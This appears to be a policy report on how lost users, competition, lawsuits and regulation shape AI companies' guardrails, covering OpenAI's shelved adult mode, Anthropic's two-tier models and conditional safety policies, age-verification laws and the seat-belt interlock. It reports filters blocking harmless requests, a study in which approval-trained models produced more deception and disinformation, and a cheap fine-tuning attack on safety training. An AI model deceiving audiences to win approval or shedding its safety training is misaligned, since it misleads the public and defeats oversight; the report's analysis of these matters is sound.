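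Governments are the smallest group of customers and can exert the most pressure. They can also ask for an exception that applies only to them, which leaves ordinary users with the same guardrails. A supplier that agrees may therefore see no change in its consumer figures unless the agreement becomes public and some consumers object, as happened to OpenAI.

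## How AI companies respond when restrictions cost them users

A company that loses customers over a restriction can keep it or drop it. It can also loosen the rule for some users, give vetted customers a less restricted version, make its filter better at distinguishing harmless requests from dangerous ones, or promise to be strict only as long as its rivals are. AI companies have tried or announced these last four options since 2025, though often for reasons that had little to do with losing users.

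### ChatGPT's abandoned adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. TechSpot points out that OpenAI had avoided explicit material until then, while its competitor Grok was famous for a "Spicy mode" and looser guardrails. Competition is therefore a plausible motive, but Altman's stated reason was to "treat adult users like adults", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*.

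OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's adult mode twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, attributes the decision to objections from inside the company and from its backers. Critics feared that the feature would encourage unhealthy attachments and expose minors to sexual content. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* had explained the earlier delay by saying that the company wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, such as making the model more intelligent and improving its personality. By the time it shelved the feature, OpenAI also wanted research on the effects of explicit chats before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

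Both explanations may be true. OpenAI closed its video app Sora in the same week, so it was also cutting products unrelated to erotica. If priorities drove the decision, competition worked against loosening restrictions, because OpenAI expected to please more people with a better assistant than with a less restricted one. If the objections drove it, employees and investors outweighed the users who wanted the feature. Such objections raise *L*, the expected cost of a looser product in the worked example with two chatbot companies, even if nobody sues.

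### Grok and the people in the pictures

xAI, which makes Grok, took the more permissive route. People then used Grok to "nudify" pictures of real people, including children, as Thurrott notes. The people in those pictures were mostly not the ones asking for them, so the harm fell on strangers who could not protest by cancelling a subscription. Governments can act for them, and the EU has since banned AI "nudification" apps.

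The scandal does not show whether permissiveness brought Grok any users. To find out, xAI could compare the number of people who came for images with the number who used Grok only for text, before and after a change in what the image tool allowed.

### One model with two levels of restriction

Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two versions, Fable 5.2 and the less restricted Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the generally available Fable 5.2 usually sends flagged cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Security teams and life scientists whose legitimate work suffers can apply for adjusted safeguards, including access to Mythos 5.2. Both versions start at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), so customers get the less restricted version by passing Anthropic's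 vetting rather than by paying more.

Offering a less restricted version to vetted users relieves the commercial pressure where it is strongest. With only one version, Anthropic would have to either give everyone the same help with hacking or risk losing firms that test software for flaws. A hobbyist or small business that fails the vetting may still switch to a competitor, and the public's safety depends on how good the vetting is. OpenAI accepts the same principle in its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy for managing risks of severe harm, which lists limiting access to trusted users as one possible safeguard.

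Safeguards can also lose a company customers who would never trigger them, by lowering the test scores that buyers compare. On a coding test called Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and the less restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. When the safeguards intervened, a weaker model usually finished the task, but on one other test Fable scored zero. The gap was smaller on a test of scientific research, where Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. That difference is well within the margin of error that Anthropic gave for the previous models on that test.

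Competition does not fully explain why there are two versions. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model to only a handful of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. It released the safeguarded Fable 5 less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The two versions therefore began as a way to widen access to a restricted model, not as a concession to users who were leaving an open one. Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to sell the model more widely, but the US government also influenced who got the looser version. Export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it for some US organisations with the government's approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

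### Blocking fewer harmless requests

A more precise filter can satisfy users without helping attackers. For its August 2026 update to Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote the rules used to train its biology classifier to describe benign uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts to comment, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests.

The next update is harder to interpret because it made a restriction both more precise and looser. Anthropic told users of its programming tool, Claude Code, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that fall came from fewer mistaken interventions. Another part came from Anthropic now letting Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, though not write the code to exploit them.

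Invented numbers show how one percentage can combine the two:

| Requests blocked | Old filter | Better filter, same rules | Better filter, looser rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked by mistake | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Searches for vulnerabilities | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Requests to write an attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 500 | 300 | 200 |

Interventions fall by 60%, and a third of that fall comes from Anthropic allowing users to look for flaws, which it used to forbid. Anthropic disclosed both changes but not how much each contributed. The looser rule may well be justified, since defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, but attackers also start by finding flaws.

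Some direct evidence suggests that customers' annoyance mattered. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic presented the changes in Fable 5.1 as a response to customer feedback. However, it had already said in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time, so it would probably have narrowed them anyway. Complaints may have affected how soon it did so and which requests it dealt with first.

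Competition may even have made the original filter stricter. Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter because refining the filter first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It cites the benefits to users as its reason for not waiting, but a company with rivals close behind also has a commercial reason to hurry. A company under less pressure might have launched later with a filter that blocked fewer students and doctors.

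### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety policies that take competitors' behaviour into account. These policies cover much more than refusals, including how the companies train models and protect them from theft.

#### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a model's capability as "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented new ones. A High model needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

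A rival might release such a model without comparable safeguards. In that case, the framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements for that kind of capability, on four conditions:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done.
- It must judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- Its own safeguards must stay "more protective than the other AI developer", and it must provide evidence of this.

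The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere. That is true for attackers who can easily use the other product, but every company can reason the same way. Suppose a careless release creates 100 units of risk, and each further company that relaxes its safeguards adds 4. If five companies do so, the total rises by a fifth, even though each adds little. The fourth condition stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to its rival's level or below, but the most careless developer still determines how far OpenAI may lower them.

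Fortune (2025) described the change as a willingness to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, and reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release anything above "medium risk". The clause is narrower than that description implies, because it allows weaker safeguards but still requires some. But rivals can influence OpenAI's decisions even when nobody invokes the clause. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose.

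*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, describes the new structure as more sensible than the old one but concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it does not specify how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

OpenAI has since tightened its precautions for its most dangerous model. In August 2026, it paused one type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause followed a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early signs that OpenAI's Astra model might reach Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. In September, OpenAI rated Astra as its first Critical model and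 concluded that the model needed stronger safeguards, according to its *Path to Astra*.

Competitors had not stopped, so for a time OpenAI feared an accident more than it feared falling behind. Most of these precautions apply inside the company, however, and customers would notice a later release rather than a refusal. The precautions are therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a restriction that drove customers away. OpenAI also said in August that it would revise the framework, and the revision may change the clause on rivals.

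#### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy set out which safeguards each level of capability would require and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put them in place. Version 3.0 replaced that general commitment in February 2026.

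The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

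The policy still contains promises that depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with highly capable models can make such an argument | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it does |
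| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" is a high bar, meaning roughly that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has helped to double the pace of AI progress. The table also leaves out the situation most likely to erode safety, in which a close rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic does not commit to a delay in that case, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the table does not cover.

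The other part of the policy covers the restrictions that users encounter. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. It may change the details as long as the protection remains at least as robust. This limits how much the company can change its biology filter to make it less annoying.

According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation influenced the revision. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is much stronger evidence of motive than exists for the adult mode or the two versions of Claude. But Anthropic was worried about the speed of development, and neither the company nor the executive mentioned users who disliked refusals in these statements.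 The case is better evidence that developers are racing each other than that users drive companies to loosen restrictions.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its word, and that some have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Anthropic can reply that pausing alone would have achieved little if everyone else carried on. Even if that is right, it doesn't address the loss of trust. A promise to be careful if others are careful works only if the others believe it, and a company that has already withdrawn one demanding promise is harder to believe.

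#### Finding out what rivals are doing

Conditional promises also require companies to know how careful their rivals are. Anthropic expects that it often won't know which of its three situations applies. Companies could share test results and safety methods, or agree to pause together when a model crosses a danger threshold. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust law may deter companies from doing either, even where the fear is unfounded.

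AI companies have reason to worry that agreeing on safety restrictions could break antitrust law, which exists partly to stop competitors from jointly limiting what they sell. If several companies agreed to refuse the same requests or delay the same kind of model, the restriction would be stable because customers would have fewer alternatives. Felstead proposes legislation and official guidance to clarify which kinds of safety cooperation are allowed. Anthropic asked US regulators for such guidance in 2024.

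### Models trained to win an audience

A company could also weaken a safeguard without deciding to, by training its model on whatever customers prefer. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how this might happen with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles.

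For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two competing messages. Twenty simulated people, each a version of GPT-4o-mini with its own personality, chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the majority's choices. A second method also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought of both messages. The researchers compared the trained model with the original on new material and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content.

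These are the results for the second method:

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Type of falsehood | Messages affected before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
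| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods and all the kinds of harm measured, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The largest increase was in disinformation, which rose 188.6%, from about one message in 60 before training to about one in 21 afterwards.

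The paper's summary makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the sales gain increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The election figures also mix results from the two models.

Training for approval usually increased falsehoods in these experiments, but the results do not show that the falsehoods caused the approval. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate after training. Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products about 40% more often but hardly sold any better.

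El and Zou also checked one result with human readers. In 925 comparisons of sales pitches, people preferred the trained Llama's version 56.2% of the time, close to the simulated result. That suggests the gain in persuasiveness was real, but it does not show how people would react once they discovered a false claim.

The simulated audiences saw only the competing messages and chose once, so they could not return a product, warn other people or sue the seller, as real customers can. The experiment therefore left out most of what makes up *L* and tested little besides the incentive to win over the audience. In a real market, customers could punish the same deception if they noticed it.

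The experiment did not measure refusals either, but Pasch's analysis of votes showed that users rate them badly. A company that trained its model mainly on users' ratings could therefore teach it to refuse less without anyone choosing to loosen the policy. Developers can counter this by scoring safety separately from helpfulness, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.

### Lawsuits, business customers and reputation

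Lawsuits can cost a company more than it would gain from loosening its restrictions. In the worked example, even if one in ten conversations cut short by a refusal led to a cancellation, a company would gain from loosening only if *L* were below about 0.52 for each user who brings in 10. If each user brings in $10 a year, that limit is $52 million a year for a company with 100 million users and $520,000 for one with a million, which a single serious lawsuit could exceed. But a small company with little money may go bankrupt before it pays for all the harm, so the threat of lawsuits can deter it less than this calculation implies.

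Lawsuits also protect some people better than others. Parents who sue the maker of a companion app, as some have sued Character.AI, can point to a particular child and to saved conversations. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used an AI model. Lawsuits should therefore do more to discourage companies from loosening rules on sexual content or children's use than from loosening rules on hacking, even though a hacking tool might do more damage. El and Zou make a similar point about deceptive marketing, where the harm usually falls on the public unless a court holds the company liable.

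Business customers do not always push for caution. Anthropic keeps data from Fable models for 30 days by default so that it can monitor for misuse, but many businesses want their data deleted immediately. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers to design a system that keeps the monitoring but stores the data in the customer's own cloud, where the customer does any human review by default. Until that system is available, eligible customers can use Fable with no data retention. These customers wanted confidentiality more than fewer refusals, but their demand temporarily weakened a safeguard.

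Concern for reputation can stop a company from loosening a restriction, as it may have done with ChatGPT's adult mode. Restrictions can also win a company admirers, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, or damage its reputation if people object to how it applies them. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with limits on helping people develop advanced language models, and did not tell users when those limits applied. It estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). Users cannot leave over a restriction they don't know about, but AI developers noticed this one and objected. Anthropic apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the limits but made them visible, and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined them.

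## Whether regulation can hold AI restrictions in place

Companies can withdraw their own promises, and the threat of lawsuits deters some of them more than others. A law can hold every supplier to the same restriction, so that none wins customers by loosening first. Whether it succeeds depends on four conditions:

1. The rule covers every close substitute. If it doesn't, users can take a refused request to a product outside the rule.
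2. Someone can check compliance. If nobody can, a company can quietly loosen its product and take customers from those that obey.
3. The restriction works well enough for users to tolerate it. If it doesn't, they look for ways to disable it.
4. The rule survives public opposition. If it doesn't, legislators repeal it.

### Age checks that half the market ignored

Since 2023, 25 US states have passed laws that require pornography sites to verify that visitors are at least 18, for example with a government ID. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked everyone in nearly all of these states instead of checking ages. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) measured where the viewers went.

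They used browsing records from about 550,000 computers and phones whose owners had agreed to install tracking software. They compared states where Pornhub shut down with states where it did not, from 16 weeks before each shutdown to eight weeks after. The software recorded visits even when someone used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection seem to come from another state or country.

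| What happened to every 100 hours spent on the 25 largest adult sites | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that never restricted access | About 50 |
| Stayed on restricted sites, probably through a VPN | About 30 |
| Moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones | About 10 |
| Stopped | About 10 |

The largest gap was therefore the sites that never complied. Of the time originally spent on sites that did comply, 59% continued there, 21% moved to other sites and 21% stopped. If all 25 sites had complied and their users had reacted in the same way, total viewing would have fallen by about 21% to 41%. The fall would have been about 21% if everyone who wanted to switch sites had used a VPN instead, and about 41% if they had all stopped watching. Full compliance could have doubled or quadrupled the effect, but most viewing would still have continued.

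The laws also shifted viewers from a site that complied to sites that did not. In the affected states, Pornhub lost 54% of its viewing time, while XVideos gained about a third and XNXX about a fifth. When companies can ignore a rule, those that do can win customers from those that comply, which increases the reward for disobeying.

Brown and colleagues inferred the 30 hours. They could not see who had a VPN, so they attributed any remaining time on the blocked sites to VPNs. The data also leave out private browsing, and 87% of the devices were computers, although most people watch pornography on phones. All the participants were adults, but the laws aim to protect children. Adults under 25 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, but households with children cut theirs more than households without, so the effect on teenagers could be larger or smaller than the effect on adults.

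Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, found a similar pattern in Google searches. They used a method called synthetic control to compare states that had passed an age-verification law with a weighted blend of states that had not. Three months after a law passed, searches for the main compliant site were 51% lower, searches for a large non-compliant site were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPNs were 23.6% higher. The 51% drop and the 48.1% rise are percentages of different starting numbers, so they don't cancel out.

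A site's own visitor count can greatly exaggerate the effect of an age-verification law. TechRadar's *The age verification effect* reports Pornhub's figure of a 77% fall in British visits after age checks began in July 2025. That count misses British users whose VPN makes them appear to be abroad. In an American state where Pornhub blocks everyone, its count of local visitors would fall by almost 100%, yet 46% of the viewing time continued.

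### What carries over to AI

AI services can also operate from abroad, and a government has little power over a provider with no staff, assets or paying customers in its territory. It has more power over a company that sells AI to businesses, because a regulator can disrupt the contracts and payments the company needs. A free foreign chatbot is harder to regulate, and in that respect is closer to XVideos.

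VPNs should be less useful for getting around some AI guardrails. Pornhub blocked visitors based on their apparent location, but a model trained to refuse a request will refuse it in every country. A VPN would help only if the company applied a local rule through a separate filter or offered a less restrictive version elsewhere.

Downloaded models are a more serious gap in regulation than anything in the pornography market. A government can stop a company from publishing a new open-weight model, but it can't recall the copies people already have. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that free programs now run compressed models on home computers, where no provider can monitor them. It also cites research in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. The attack also worked on a closed OpenAI model, through a service that let customers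 train their own version, so a rule that covered only open-weight models would leave part of the problem in place.

Gomes argues that restricting access to AI without offering a supervised alternative leads people to use it unsupervised. He cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. An organisation could count towards that 69% because of a single employee, so the survey shows that prohibited use is common across workplaces but not how much work it involves.

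A rule can also affect products outside the jurisdiction that passed it. Researchers at Georgia Tech studied websites' age checks in two states that require them and one that doesn't. Compliance was low, but they found evidence that sites which adopt the checks may use them regardless of local law. AI companies may likewise keep a restriction in places that don't require it, just as carmakers may sell the EU version of a car in Switzerland.

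How much the remaining gaps matter depends on who uses them. A teenager who wants a fake nude picture of a classmate may give up if it means installing an image model at home, but someone planning a biological attack would not be deterred so easily.

### Checking what a model refuses

A regulator can test a chatbot by sending requests that it should refuse, but models' replies vary randomly, so a single test can miss a problem. If a model answers a forbidden request one time in ten, as GPT-4 did with the cartoon request in Kireyev's logs, a single test has a 90% chance of missing it, while a user who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting an answer. If the model answers only once in 1,000 attempts, the regulator needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of catching it. Software can send that many prompts cheaply, but only for requests that the regulator has thought of.

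Companies can also change a filter overnight, so a regulator learns little about next month's product from a single inspection before release. A dishonest company might recognise the inspector's account and treat it differently, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to behave differently during laboratory tests. Inspectors would do better to keep testing after release, using ordinary accounts.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor models in use, verify what a company is running, and enforce rules on it. Fifteen rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially, so the components exist, but this does not show that they would satisfy a regulator. The ratings hold only if the company cooperates and the user has limited skill, and none of the twenty methods is adequate against a state that runs a model itself. The ratings also exclude models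 that people run on their own hardware. They are largely one person's judgment, although a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

A regulator must be able to punish violations as well as detect them. Anyone can open XVideos and see whether it checks ages. Louisiana's law allows fines of up to $5,000 a day, but it was unclear whether American states could sue foreign companies, and XVideos continued to operate without checking ages. States have since become more aggressive. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's law in June 2025, and Florida has sued both XVideos and XNXX, so compliance may rise from the low levels the researchers measured.

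### The seat-belt interlock

From 15 August 1973, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required new cars without automatic protection, such as airbags, to have an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. The restriction worked and covered nearly every new car, but the requirement lasted about a year.

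Belt use rose immediately. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes two studies that compared 1974 models, which had the interlock, with 1973 models, which had only a buzzer and a light. About 28% of drivers of the 1973 models wore belts in both studies, compared with 59% of drivers of the 1974 models in one study and about 67% in the other. If the two groups of drivers were otherwise alike, the interlock led roughly half of those who would have gone without a belt to wear one.

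Many of the others disabled the interlock. Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative campaigner, wrote in a newspaper column that 41% of drivers of 1974 models had found a way around it, and that she was one of them. Her figure matches the share of drivers the first study observed without a belt. The effect then faded as more people disconnected the device. Automotive Fleet reported a later survey in which belt use was 29.2% in 1974 models and 21.1% in 1976 models, which never had the interlock. The difference in belt use between cars with and without the interlock had shrunk from more than 30 percentage points to about eight.

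NHTSA had some warning of this. Before the mandate, it had funded a trial in rental cars, where drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with the interlock and on 49% to 51% with a buzzer alone. The difference was not statistically significant. A third of drivers said they would disconnect the system in their own car. The interlock also annoyed people in little danger, because they had to buckle up even to let the engine idle or move the car slowly.

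After many complaints, Congress ended the interlock requirement in 1974. It also barred NHTSA from requiring any warning sound longer than eight seconds, according to the Transportation Research Board. The rule before the interlock had required a buzzer lasting at least a minute, so the backlash left drivers with a weaker rule than the earlier one. When researchers tested the new eight-second reminder in rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1% of drivers wore belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder.

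Laws aimed at drivers later succeeded where the interlock had failed. States began requiring people to wear seat belts in 1984, and use rose from 14% that year to 62% in 1992. By 2022, about 91.6% of front-seat occupants wore them, according to NHTSA (2025). An interlock might provoke much less opposition today because it would constrain only people who don't already buckle up, who are now fewer than one in ten front-seat occupants, compared with about seven in ten drivers in 1973.

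Interlocks for drink-drivers support that explanation. These devices stop a car from starting if the driver has been drinking, and courts impose them on offenders. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* reports that the number in use grew by 10% to 15% a year after the first national standard in 1992, to more than 300,000. They are at least as intrusive as the seat-belt interlock, but most voters never have to use one.

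By this measure, a guardrail against biological weapons should be politically safe, because it hinders few people. A rule against romantic chat would affect a large share of companion-app users, but they are a small share of the electorate. Smaller groups with influence, such as software companies whose work a filter interrupts, may instead be the ones that endanger AI rules.

### What the current AI rules fix

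Few existing or proposed AI rules tell a company what its product must refuse. Most fix a process, such as hiring an auditor, and leave the company to decide how restrictive the product should be:

| Rule | What it fixes | Who it covers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on nudification apps | A restriction | Suppliers of AI systems in the EU, and people who use them to make the banned images | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
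| California's companion-chatbot law | A restriction and a default for minors, and a process for conversations about suicide | Companies that offer companion chatbots in California | Lawsuits by people it has harmed, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| White House accord | A process | Six companies | None, because it is voluntary |
| Three proposals in Congress | Mostly a process, with a power to block dangerous models | Developers of the most advanced models | A blocked model, and in one proposal liability for harm |

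#### The EU ban

The EU ban on AI "nudifier" apps followed the outrage over Grok's nudified pictures, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). Negotiators agreed on the ban in May 2026, and it has applied since 2 December.

The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that nobody may supply an AI system designed to make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, or use a system for that purpose. Companies also may not supply any AI system without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images. This last rule matters most for competition because it requires general image tools to keep a guardrail they could otherwise drop.

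One of the European Parliament's negotiators called the result "an outright ban on AI nudification apps", which is accurate for apps built for that purpose. A general-purpose image tool can stay on sale if its safeguards are reasonable, and regulators have not yet shown how strictly they will interpret "reasonable".

The maximum fine is severe for a large company but may not deter a small one. The EU's AI Act, which bans nudification apps, normally caps fines at €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies the cap is the lower of the two. A nudification app with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €70,000. The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices, so publishing a nudification model in the EU is also illegal.

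#### California's law

California's Senate Bill 243 (2025), in force since January 2026, combines all three types of rule. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop its companion chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the user to engage in sexual conduct. By default, the chatbot must also remind the minor at least every three hours to take a break. For users of any age, the company must have a procedure for handling suicidal thoughts that includes referring them to crisis services.

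A company's duties towards minors depend on whether it knows a user is a minor, and the law does not require it to check ages. A company that asks fewer questions about age may therefore have fewer duties. People who suffer harm can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This right to sue raises *L*, the expected cost of a looser product, and raises it most for companies with many young users.

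#### Voluntary commitments and pending bills

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. An auditor could discover that a company had loosened a guardrail, but these commitments don't oblige the company to restore it. The Chinese developers of the best open-weight models are not among the six signatories.

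The three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ in how they would use it:

- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when a model unintentionally harms third parties.

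Requiring approval before release would give an American regulator the same kind of leverage that European authorities had over Tesla's speed offset. The requirement would protect a restriction for longer if companies also needed approval to loosen it later. Liability instead makes companies pay for more of the harm to strangers. In the worked example, both companies kept their restriction once they had to pay for more than about 12% of the harm. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so California could keep its own.

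### Three ways to design a restriction

Lawmakers can require a restriction that nobody can remove, as with the EU's nudification ban, or a default that users can switch off, as with intelligent speed assistance (ISA). They can also require a restriction that the company lifts for people who prove their age or profession, as with age checks on pornography. Anthropic does this voluntarily for biologists and security teams it has vetted.

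Verification keeps the product available to legitimate users in theory, but many of them refuse to go through with it. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*, invited 1,635 adults to watch clips from R-rated films. Participants first had to prove their age to a company called AgeGuardian, which the researchers had invented. The share who completed the check depended on the method:

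| Method | Completed the check |
|---|---|
| Ticking a box | 99% |
| Estimating age from an email address | 86% |
| Estimating age from the face | 51% |
| Photographing a government ID | 23–27% |
| Government ID with a check that the person is really there | 18% |

Promising to use the data only for verification, or to delete it afterwards, made no significant difference. People might accept more trouble for something they need than for a few film clips, and might trust a company they have heard of. A scientist whose work depends on a model would probably show an ID, but someone with an embarrassing medical question might not.

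To compare the designs, take an example with partly invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 people have a legitimate use for a restricted function and 10 want to misuse it. Legitimate users complete each check at the rates from the experiment. An ID check stops eight of the misusers, and an email check stops five.

| Design | Legitimate users who lose access | Misusers stopped | Legitimate users lost for each misuser stopped |
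|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can remove it | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| ID check | 750 | 8 | 94 |
| Email check | 140 | 5 | 28 |
| Default that users can switch off | 0 | 0 | – |

Replacing the email check with the ID check stops three more misusers but shuts out another 610 legitimate users, or about 200 for each extra misuser. That could be worthwhile for help with a biological weapon, where one success might kill thousands, but it would be hard to justify for violent fiction. The total ban looks harmful here only because the function has so many legitimate uses. Generating child sexual abuse images has no legitimate use, so a restriction that nobody can remove is the obvious choice.

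The default stops nobody in this example because everyone wants to use the function. It works best against harm that people cause by accident or on impulse, as when a driver fails to notice a lower speed limit. It suits AI features that protect the user, such as a reminder to take a break, better than features that protect strangers from the user. As with ISA, an off switch also gives people less reason to oppose the rule.

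### The case against mandates

Regulation can burden legitimate users well beyond the restricted product. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that if people use VPNs to escape age checks, lawmakers may want to ban VPNs, which employees commonly use to connect to their company's network, or block Tor, a system for anonymous browsing. A proposed Californian law would apply age rules to every operating system, including open-source ones such as Linux. For AI, the equivalent would be controls on which models people may run on their own computers, and more complete controls would intrude more on people who have done nothing wrong.

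Mandates can also favour large companies. Suppose a rule requires tests and audits that cost $5 million a year. That is five cents per user for a company with 100 million users but $5 per user for one with a million. A companion app of the smaller size that earns $12 to $15 per user, as Replika does, would spend at least a third of its revenue on compliance. Legislators can exempt small companies, but newcomers could then offer products with fewer restrictions. Basing the requirements on the danger of the product instead of the size of the company would partly avoid this problem, since a small app with a harmless purpose would have little to test.

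A rule can also preserve a poor restriction for decades. In January 2025, American law still required a car's audible seat-belt warning to last at least four seconds, although most vehicles already had alerts of at least 90 seconds. NHTSA concluded that the minimum was outdated because consumers accepted much longer reminders. It ordered carmakers to fit front-seat warnings that continue until the occupant buckles up, starting in September 2026. In April 2026, after petitions against the rule, NHTSA (2026) delayed the compliance dates.

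In the meantime, carmakers had voluntarily improved on the law. Ford introduced a longer reminder in its 2000 models, and Euro NCAP gave extra points for such systems. Voluntary progress was uneven, however, and only about 47% of 2022 models had a reminder for the rear seats. A legal minimum does little harm when companies can exceed it, but an AI law that specified a particular filter could force them to keep it after a more precise one became available. The EU's requirement for "reasonable safety measures" avoids that problem but is vague.

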